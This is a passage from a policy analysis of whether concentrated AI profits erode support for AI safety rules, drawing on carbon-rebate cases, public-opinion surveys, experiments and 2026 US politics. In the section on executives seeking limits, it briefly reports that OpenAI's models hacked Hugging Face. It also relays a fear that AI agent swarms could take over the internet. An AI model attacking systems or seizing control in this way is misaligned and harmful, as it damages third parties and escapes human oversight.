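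The payments to individual miners probably don't explain the Socialists' gains, which were no larger in municipalities where miners made up more of the population. The party gained more in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. Union officials had held local assemblies to explain the talks and the result, and union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. Comparing one province with two others gives weak evidence, since Asturias may differ in other ways. Still, it fits interviews in which union and business negotiators said that the government wanted to close the mines sooner than they did, but that they respected the minister's honesty about it. They accepted a loss partly because they thought the procedure was fair.

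The closures also went ahead. Coal's share of Spain's electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

The promise would be hard to copy on a large scale. The €250 million works out to about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 miners and subcontractors who were to lose their jobs, on top of their redundancy pay. Spending as much per head on a million office workers displaced by AI would cost a government €149 billion.

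### Rebates that few people noticed

Canada and Switzerland have tried something close to the French plan. Switzerland began returning part of its carbon tax revenue to residents in 2008. Canada's federal government introduced a carbon charge in 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned the revenue to households there. About 80% of those households got back more than they paid.

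Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the carbon tax began and the first rebates arrived (*Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, 2022). Support in Ontario, where people received a rebate, ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32%.

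Many Canadians hadn't noticed their carbon rebate, which came as a credit on one adult's tax return. Just after the payments, only 55% of Ontarians and 75% of people in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. On average, people in Saskatchewan guessed the rebate was $268, but the true average was $444. Party loyalty affected support for carbon pricing far more than the size of the rebate did. By May 2020, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, against 13% of Conservatives.

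Showing Canadians their rebate didn't raise their support for the tax. Mildenberger and colleagues showed half of their respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the rebate displayed prominently. This made them less likely to believe that the rebate covered their costs, and the change was concentrated among Conservatives. The mock-up didn't show what the tax cost them, so people who overestimated that cost may have found the real rebate disappointingly small.

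Swiss residents knew even less about their rebate. Each received 5.35 francs a month as a discount on health insurance, but after more than ten years only 12% knew that the carbon tax revenue went back to the public. Asking people to look up the discount on their own insurance papers raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it didn't raise support for increasing the tax, even slightly. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate.

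Canada then made its rebate easier to notice. From July 2022 it paid households directly every three months, and in 2024 it renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate so that people would connect it with the charge. By then the charge had risen from $20 to $80 a tonne, and prices generally had risen fast. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years on the slogan "axe the tax". In March 2025, on his first day as prime minister, the Liberal Mark Carney cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and the rebates ended soon afterwards.

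The Liberals had also damaged their own case. In October 2023 they suspended the carbon charge on heating oil for three years. Many homes in the Atlantic provinces, where the party held most of the seats, burned oil, while most prairie homes burned natural gas and went on paying. A minister then suggested that the prairies might do better if they elected more Liberals. Prairie residents had good reason to think that the rules were not the same for everyone, a problem that rebates could not fix.

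Canada repealed its carbon charge even though most households had for years received regular rebates worth more than they paid. The rebates did not win enough support to save the charge. This doesn't prove that rebates are useless, because the government had been in power for more than nine years and was unpopular for many reasons, and nobody knows how long the charge would have lasted without rebates.

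### When compensation works

These cases suggest that compensation has to be visible and early to win public support, though each condition rests on only one or two examples. Swiss support rose a little when people saw the money, but Canada's later experience shows that visible payments aren't enough. The money also has to arrive before a dispute between parties has fixed what people believe. Spain settled its terms before it closed the coal mines, while the French government raised its carbon tax for years and it was mainly economists who proposed dividends.

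Local benefits seem to win more support than small payments to everyone. Residents of a mining town can see a new employer, but a €110 dividend is easy to miss in a household's budget, and the household can't easily tell whether it exceeded the tax. The results in Spain suggest that a local policy can also persuade people who receive nothing themselves.

Above all, someone people trust has to vouch for the deal. Estimates from two academics failed to convince 88% of the French households that wrongly expected to lose out, and many Canadian Conservatives didn't believe the figures on their own tax forms. Spanish miners, by contrast, heard about their deal from unions that had negotiated it for them and could have refused to sign. Compensation therefore does little to overcome distrust. It works best where a trusted organisation already exists, and a distrusted government will struggle to get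 credit even for money it has paid.

### What carries over to AI

French drivers, Milanese car owners and Spanish miners resented what climate policies would cost them, whereas people who resent AI fortunes are angry about the technology's profits. Most AI safety rules cost these people almost nothing.

Compensation can therefore do less for AI rules than its supporters might hope. A climate rebate wins support by lowering what a policy costs people. If an audit of an AI company adds only $2 to a user's subscription, a yearly dividend from AI profits has almost no cost to offset. The dividend could raise support only by giving the user more confidence in the rule or the people who apply it, and none of these climate studies shows that payments do this. The Swiss who learned about their discount liked the tax a little more but were no more willing to strengthen it.

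Alaska's oil dividend is a closer parallel to an AI dividend, because it shares an industry's proceeds instead of refunding a tax. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly sum from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend is very popular, and Alaskan politicians of both parties tend to favour more drilling. The state's jobs and budget also depend on oil, so the dividend may have little to do with that support. But Alaska's experience gives no reason to expect people who share in an industry's profits to want stricter rules for it.

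The findings on fairness apply better to AI. People judge a regulation largely by whether it spreads its burden fairly, so a rule that makes the richest companies pay for their own testing should strike them as fair. The Milanese drivers would probably approve, since they wanted big firms and government to take more of the responsibility. Exemptions are the main danger. An AI law that exempted a company with White House connections would look like favoritism, as Canada's carbon tax exemption for heating oil did.

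Some safety rules would impose real losses, and the Milan case applies directly to those. If a regulator suspended a model that small businesses relied on, a fixed refund from the developer would limit the damage, provided the law promised it in advance and businesses didn't have to apply for it. People who had to fight for a refund after the suspension would already have blamed the regulator.

Job losses from AI would be harder to compensate than mine closures. The Spanish agreement covered an industry with known members and strong unions, concentrated in a few small valleys. Displaced junior accountants and programmers live everywhere, few belong to a union, and most would find it hard to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. A national payment to them would look more like the French dividend, a modest sum that people have to take on trust. An offer from AI companies, such as the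 public stakes and funds that OpenAI has proposed, would also face the distrust that many people already feel toward those companies. Terms negotiated by unions or state governments would be more likely to win acceptance.

Canada's repeal also suggests that voters object more to costs they can see. Carney abolished the carbon charge that households saw at the petrol pump but kept the separate carbon price on large industrial plants. The opposition had campaigned on the price of petrol and home heating. Industrial plants pass some of their carbon costs on to customers, but no bill shows it. Most AI safety rules resemble the industrial price, because voters may want cheaper AI but few will ever see a charge for a safety audit.

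## What surveys and experiments about AI show

Evidence from vaccination and carbon taxes can only suggest how people will react to fortunes made from AI. Since 2023, pollsters and researchers have asked people about AI directly, and some have tested how messages change their answers. These studies cover most of the steps by which concentrated gains could weaken support for safety rules, but none tests all the steps together.

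### Who people expect to gain

In November 2023, the polling firm YouGov showed 6,056 Americans and Canadians a short video about ChatGPT and asked them what would happen if a company adopted a similar tool. Most expected the company to gain, mainly through higher profits. They expected better products but not lower prices, and few expected higher pay or more hiring for workers. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, then sorted the respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers.

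| Group | Share | What its members expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers, lowers pay, worsens products and raises prices, and only companies gain |
| Complementers | 33.5% | It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference |

The largest group, the Substituters, therefore already believed that companies would take the gains from AI at everyone else's expense. Respondents could choose up to three policies from a list of ten, and Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing and regulating AI. They were also more likely to choose cutting immigration, which suggests that many of them were thinking about jobs. The list presented AI regulation as a way to limit job losses, so their choice is weak evidence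 of whether they support testing models for catastrophic risks.

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States, but in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party. Politicians on the left or the right could therefore appeal to them.

Just Capital's *The Just Report* found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Most groups preferred cash payments funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership stakes and spending on retraining and AI safety.

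Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports on a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats. In the poll, 55% of people chose a statement that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. That was nearly double the share who chose the free-market alternative. But some people may have chosen the statement only because it held companies responsible for lost jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes another poll, in which even Trump voters preferred broad sharing of AI's products and profits to private ownership.

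In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about making AI companies give half of their stock to a public wealth fund like the one Sanders has proposed. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% were in favour. Support fell only to 64% when the question named Sanders, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. TNW cautions that redistribution usually polls better in the abstract than in its details, and Schena (2026) notes that creating the fund would require many hard choices. The 69% is probably a better measure of how people feel about AI companies than of how they would vote on a detailed plan.

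TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* reports that 89% of people in the same poll wanted AI companies to disclose their safety test results. If both figures describe the same population, at least 58% of Americans (69 + 89 − 100) want both the public fund and the disclosure. The poll can't show whether resentment of AI companies raises or lowers support for disclosure, because nobody knows what the same people would have said if AI's profits had been smaller.

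### Support for rules among people who distrust politicians

Americans want the government to control AI even though they have little confidence in the people who run the government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Yet few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

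In a separate survey of 2,840 voters, Verasight found that 57% wanted significant regulation of AI, 34% wanted some and 9% wanted little. Among Republicans, 54% wanted significant regulation. Pharmaceuticals was the only other industry for which a majority of Republicans wanted regulation, and distrust of drug companies is also high.

Support for particular safety rules looks higher still. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with Republicans only five points behind Democrats. The institute campaigns for such rules, and it asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement. Even after correcting for a moderate bias, a large majority would remain in favor.

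Support this high could still have fallen because of resentment. A drop in support for an off switch from 90% to 86%, for example, would be noticeable only if earlier polls had asked the same question. The polls also provide little evidence of how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September 2026 survey of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a group that Alex Bores founded after losing his race for Congress. Voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues.

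### Job losses and faith in democracy

The clearest experimental support for the worry comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). The paper begins with a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On average, respondents leaned only slightly towards the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, at 3.16 on a five-point scale. Those who held this view more strongly were less satisfied with democracy and less likely to engage in politics about technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views and social background.

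Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant saw a scenario in which AI either replaced more human work than it created or did the reverse. In both countries, people who saw the first scenario reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* describes the effect as very large and independent of people's politics or earlier attitudes to technology.

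The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which scenario changed people's minds. Suppose trust in democracy would have averaged 50 on a 100-point scale among people who saw neither scenario. Scores of 40 after the job-losing scenario and 50 after the job-creating one would mean that bad news lowers trust, while scores of 50 and 60 would mean that good news raises it. The gap is 10 points either way, but only the first result supports the claim that AI's economic effects damage trust.

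Granulo and colleagues also didn't ask about safety rules, and their scenarios described jobs, not profits. Someone who has lost faith in democracy may still want inspectors at OpenAI, as the permit model of Aghion and colleagues would predict. University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* adds that the study didn't examine the psychological reasons for the effect. For instance, people might feel that elected governments are powerless against technology without thinking that anyone has treated them unfairly.

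The fall in willingness to engage may matter more to the safety coalition than the fall in trust, because opinions affect legislation only when people act on them. The researchers think these declines are avoidable. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that AI's effect on work isn't fixed and that democratic choices can shape it.

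### Does trust in government predict support for AI rules?

If people who distrust the government also oppose AI rules, a fall in trust could endanger those rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether distrustful people do oppose such rules, using answers from 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how strongly participants agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average answer was 5.28.

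Among people similar in age, income, education, politics and views of AI, those with high trust in their national government scored 0.123 points higher on support for regulation than those with low trust. The standard error was 0.079, so the true difference probably lies between about −0.03 and 0.28, a range that includes zero. People who saw AI as mainly a risk to society scored 0.634 points higher than those who saw it as mainly an opportunity. Trust in technology companies and left-right politics made no clear difference.

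Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

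People had to choose one proposal from each pair. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over companies or for international over national rules. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was small enough to be due to chance.

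People with high trust in government preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than people with low trust did. So distrust may lead people to accept self-regulation by companies without making them care less about safety. Brazilians, for example, slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern complex technologies. This is a problem for binding safety rules, because companies can't be relied on to write their own.

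Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis of trust was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it before collecting the data. The sample was large, but about four in ten respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. Those who passed had a slightly stronger preference for safety.

An earlier, nationally representative survey of Americans in 2023 had different results. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support these measures.

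The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **The question.** Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" costs nothing, while a ban could take away tools that people use. Hetherington's account, in which trust matters most when a policy asks for a sacrifice, predicts that trust will affect support for the ban more.
- **The sample.** Trust in government might matter in the United States and not in most of the other six countries. The seven-country estimate would average out the difference.
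- **The date.** In 2023 an American who trusted the federal government was trusting President Biden's administration, which had begun to set rules for AI. By December 2025 the president was Trump, who opposed most of them. Trusting the government no longer implied wanting it to regulate.

The difference in questions seems the most likely explanation, because it fits the German results on voluntary and compulsory vaccination. A single survey that asked both questions could test this. For now, it seems that distrust poses little threat to general support for regulation but a larger one to support for pauses and bans.

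What people think of a particular law may matter more than either kind of trust. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were too strict, appropriate or too weak, and on which parties they favoured. Similarly, beliefs about a climate policy's fairness and effectiveness predicted support for it much better than trust did.

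### What economic messages do to demand for rules

Surveys like these compare different people, so they can't show what would happen if the same people came to see AI's economic effects differently. The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closer to showing this, and unlike Granulo and colleagues, they included a control group. In late 2024 they randomly gave each participant either one of three statements by an invented politician or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced statement combined the two.

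Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The table shows how each statement changed that share and the share who gave job losses as a reason.

| Statement | Want intervention | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

The pessimistic statement therefore raised demand for government action, the opposite of what the worry predicts. Because Battiston and colleagues assigned the statements at random, the 6.7 points reflect all of the statement's effects on that demand, including any from lost trust in politicians. If the statement did make people more distrustful, its other effects more than offset that.

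The experiment also shows that bad economic news need not make people passive. The fall of about 3 points in willingness to sign a petition came from the optimistic and balanced statements, not the pessimistic one. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Granulo and colleagues that the prospect of job losses makes people less willing to engage. The results may differ because they compared that prospect with good news instead of no news, or because the pessimistic statement in this experiment ended with a politician promising to help, which may encourage people more than a bare forecast. However, while about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, only about 3% did.

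People who read bad news about AI wanted more government action, but this extra demand didn't favour AI regulation in particular. Battiston and colleagues asked people to choose among nine policies, including stricter regulation or the break-up of large technology companies. All three statements raised support for such constraints, for redistribution and for education by similar small amounts. Support for a robot tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

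Workers who see a direct threat to their own jobs seem to have clearer preferences. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, summarised by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of AI models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for traditional redistribution. In an earlier experiment by Gallego and colleagues, information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lose out.

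These results count against the idea that economic anxiety will make voters lose interest in restrictions and ask only for money. But slowing office automation is a different goal from preventing a catastrophe, and an automation tax could satisfy these workers without requiring any safety tests. By contrast, in Zhang's 2022 studies, information about automation changed people's beliefs about its risks but not which policies they wanted.

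The survey by Sacchi and Buzzelli is the only one here that asked people to consider whether companies profit from replacing workers. Respondents wanted the strictest workplace rules when job losses brought firms no extra profit. They may have thought it more wasteful to lose jobs for nothing than for a gain, or they may have assumed that some of the profit would eventually reach them through taxes, investment or lower prices. Voters on the left wanted stricter rules overall, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to AI's effects on jobs as other voters.

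### People who benefit from AI want fewer limits on it

Several experiments suggest that people who benefit from AI become less willing to accept safety rules, the opposite of what the proposals to share AI's gains assume. In July 2023, for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three realistic work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, to 1,041 British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

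The people who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI. They were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it, and no more worried about their own jobs. But they supported more generous social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about those who wouldn't.

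Using AI increased support for sharing its gains but reduced support for restraining it, an uncomfortable combination for the safety coalition. Both changes occurred within a survey that took most people about half an hour. If the effect lasts and more people rely on AI at work, support for limits on it could fall for reasons unrelated to distrust or unfairness.

Other evidence points the same way. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a positive message about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. In the seven-country survey, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs than among people with none of these. The more advantaged group probably expects the most from AI, but it also differs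 from others in many other ways.

It is less clear whether wider gains would also reduce demand for redistribution. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, notes that workers most exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings. It argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution, the opposite of what Haslberger and colleagues found after their short trial.

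A dividend paid to everyone might not affect support for safety rules in the same way as a useful chatbot, since people can welcome the money and still dislike the company that pays it. If it did, concentrated gains might even help safety rules, because fewer people would be satisfied beneficiaries.

Most of these experiments took place in the United States or Britain, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, which found that attitudes to AI differed by country and that hostility on the left was largely confined to those two.

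### Comparing the two routes from unfairness to support

News of AI fortunes could change support for safety rules by two routes. The worry concerns the indirect route, in which the news lowers trust and lower trust then reduces support. The optimists expect a direct effect, in which the news makes people want AI companies restrained, whatever they think of the government. The total effect is the sum of the two:

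total effect = (*a* × *b*) + *c*

Here *a* is how much the news changes trust, *b* is how much a change in trust changes support, and *c* is the direct effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that high trust in government goes with 0.123 points more support for regulation on their seven-point scale. If we use that figure as *b* and assume, only for illustration, that news of AI fortunes moves 10 people in every 100 from high trust to low trust, the indirect effect on average support is −0.10 × 0.123, or about −0.012 points.

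Nobody has measured the direct effect of such news, so the example assumes that it also leads 5 in 100 people to see AI as mainly a risk instead of mainly an opportunity, perhaps because they conclude that its makers care only about money. Since people who see AI as a risk score 0.634 points higher, this shift adds 0.05 × 0.634, or about 0.032 points. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

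| Assumption | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate for trust (*b* = 0.123) | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.019 |
| Highest plausible estimate for trust (*b* = 0.28) | −0.028 | +0.032 | +0.004 |
| Best estimate for trust, but no one sees AI as riskier | −0.012 | 0 | −0.012 |

In the first row, support would fall only if the news made more than five people lose trust in the government for every one it convinced that AI is dangerous. In the last row, support does fall, as the worry predicts, but by less than 1% of the typical spread in people's answers, which is too little for most polls to detect.

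These calculations assume that the correlations are causal. People who trust the government, or who see AI as risky, may differ from other people in ways that Lundgren and Tallberg couldn't adjust for. The scale also measures agreement that AI requires regulation, which is easier to give than support for a particular law.

For a pause or a ban, trust may matter more. With the other assumptions in the first row unchanged, support would fall if *b* were above about 0.32, between two and three times the seven-country estimate. Bullock and colleagues found that trust predicts support for such measures, so *b* could be that large.

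### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to tell randomly chosen people that AI's gains are going to a few firms, then measure their trust and their support for safety rules. Several experiments have come close to this. The table shows what each experiment varied and whether it measured these two outcomes.

| Study | What researchers varied | Trust in institutions measured? | Support for AI rules measured? |
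|---|---|---|---|
| Granulo and colleagues | Whether AI replaces or creates jobs | Yes, trust in democracy | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Predictions about jobs and the economy | No | Partly, as demand for intervention and for constraints on big technology companies |
| Vesely and Amaris | Whether income gaps come from AI | No | No, only preferred income distribution |
| Bottan and Preuss | Whether people learn that AI may reward a wealthy few | No | Yes, but before they learn it |

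Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people to choose how income should be distributed in scenarios where income gaps either did or didn't come from the use of AI. This design isolates AI-driven inequality better than a story about job losses does, but it measures only how people would share money, not whether they support AI safety rules.

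*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026, comes closest to testing whether concentrated gains from AI weaken support for AI rules. The researchers planned to tell half of 1,500 participants that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, shares, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. But participants were to answer the questions on AI regulation before reading this message, which was meant to test opinions on wealth inequality and capital taxes. Moving the regulation questions to the end for a random half of participants would have given the first direct evidence on whether concentrated gains affect support for AI rules. The planned outcomes don't include trust.

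A full test would need to vary trust as well as fairness. If researchers only measure trust after people read about AI fortunes, they can't tell whether lower trust caused any fall in support or simply accompanied it. They could use four groups instead:

1. People who read neutral facts about AI and about an independent AI regulator.
2. People who read that a few firms are taking most of AI's gains, and that the regulator is independent.
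3. People who read neutral facts about AI, and that the regulator hires its staff from AI companies.
4. People who read about both the gains and the hiring.

If concentrated gains weaken support for safety rules, support should be lower in the second group than in the first, or at least much lower in the fourth than in the third. If resentment strengthens support, the second group should want stricter rules than the first. The questions should cover both cheap rules, such as audits, and costly ones, such as a pause, and should ask separately about trust in companies, politicians, regulators and safety researchers. Asking people to rank safety rules against a jobs programme and a dividend would also test whether economic grievances make safety a lower priority.

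Such a study would have to be large, because support is already high and the expected changes are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in a share *p*, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people. If 80% support a rule and the news moves that by 3 points, *n* = 15.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03², or about 2,800. Four groups would need about 11,200 people, slightly fewer than the 11,418 whom Battiston and colleagues recruited. Bottan and Preuss, with 750 people on each side of their comparison, could have reliably detected only a change of about 6 points.

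## What AI politics in 2025 and 2026 shows

Nobody has run an experiment that would settle whether AI fortunes weaken support for safety rules, but American politics since 2025 provides a rougher test, because legislators and voters have had to make decisions about AI. The four views imply different outcomes, depending on whether distrust, resentment, rival grievances or money matters most. However, each event had several causes, and the November 2026 elections fell in a strong year for Democrats.

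### Executives ask for limits and the president refuses

In July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. On 12 September Amodei made a similar appeal in an essay. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he feared that a swarm of AI agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked for an exemption from antitrust law so competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs a third AI company, agreed with the call to slow down.

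Trump answered the next day, conceding that "we can put guardrails" but blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On Monday he went further, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

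On the distrust view, a populist leader would use anger at AI fortunes to attack the people warning about AI. Trump did attack them, but in defense of the AI boom. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and did not accuse the executives of profiting from fear. David Sacks, who had made that accusation in 2025, now argued that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

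Concentrated gains may have mattered in a different way, through the president's incentives. Shares slipped on Monday morning because slower AI development would mean fewer orders for chips and data centres. When a few AI companies account for much of a stock market rise, any president who wants credit for the rise has a reason to dislike safety rules, even if voters want them.

On 19 September Trump blamed the "hoax" on Democrats and promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. His tone then softened, though his policy changed less. In early October he announced a task force on what he now called super intelligence, and Reuters reported in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful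 management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

People who haven't thought much about an issue often adopt the position of a leader they trust, which political scientists call taking a *cue*. If Trump's posts worked as a cue, Republicans should have become less worried about AI while Democrats did not. As with Canada's vaccination certificates, the test is whether one group changed more than the other. Most of the September polls were taken only once, so they can't show a change and give only part of the answer.

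Few Republicans seem to have followed Trump at first. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on the two days after the "hoax" posts, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% weren't sure. Asked whether safety or innovation mattered more, 73% of Republicans chose safety, seven points fewer than Democrats.

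Other polls show a wider gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. Both polls can be right, since someone may want safety put first without thinking the danger very serious. Trump's argument about China may also appeal to more of his voters than the word "hoax" does. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but the public was split on whether to slow down if this meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

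One survey did find opinion moving in Trump's favour. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and early October, while the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could move a share by about four points, so only the fall in unfavourable views looks real, and only barely. A majority in the October survey still disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

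Republican politicians also gave their voters mixed cues. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying Trump had been referring only to the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years.

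In the autumn of 2026, an attack on AI safety experts persuaded few voters to side with Trump, and his softer language in November suggests he moved towards the voters more than they moved towards him. This is evidence against the distrust view, but it covers only a few weeks. Republican support for school vaccine requirements took years to fall, after a long fight over compulsion. If a future president and the whole Republican leadership attacked a particular regulator together, they might persuade more voters.

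### Sanders and Casar join inequality to safety

On the left, anger about AI fortunes has become part of the case for safety rules. Earlier in 2026 Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged Democrats to become "AI populists". He wanted them to stand with people who believed that AI would "make a few billionaires into trillionaires while making millions of Americans poorer" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). By September he and Bernie Sanders were also objecting that a few people would control AI, saying "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

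The bill they introduced on 23 September would ban two kinds of AI, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The first is AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

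The summary contains nothing about sharing AI's profits. Sanders put that idea in a separate wealth fund bill in June, so a legislator can support the ban and reject the tax. At least on paper, this avoids one problem Leicht feared, because safety doesn't have to compete with redistribution in the same bill. Sanders's March bill with Ocasio-Cortez did not define "safe", but the bill six months later was entirely about safety. Dahlkamp and Brugger connect the change to a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, so the attacks may have contributed more to it than the concentration of AI wealth did.

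Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrain supported it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of current development. Sanders and Casar attacked the companies' executives but enlisted the support of their staff, which would be unexpected if populists treated every expert as a company spokesman.

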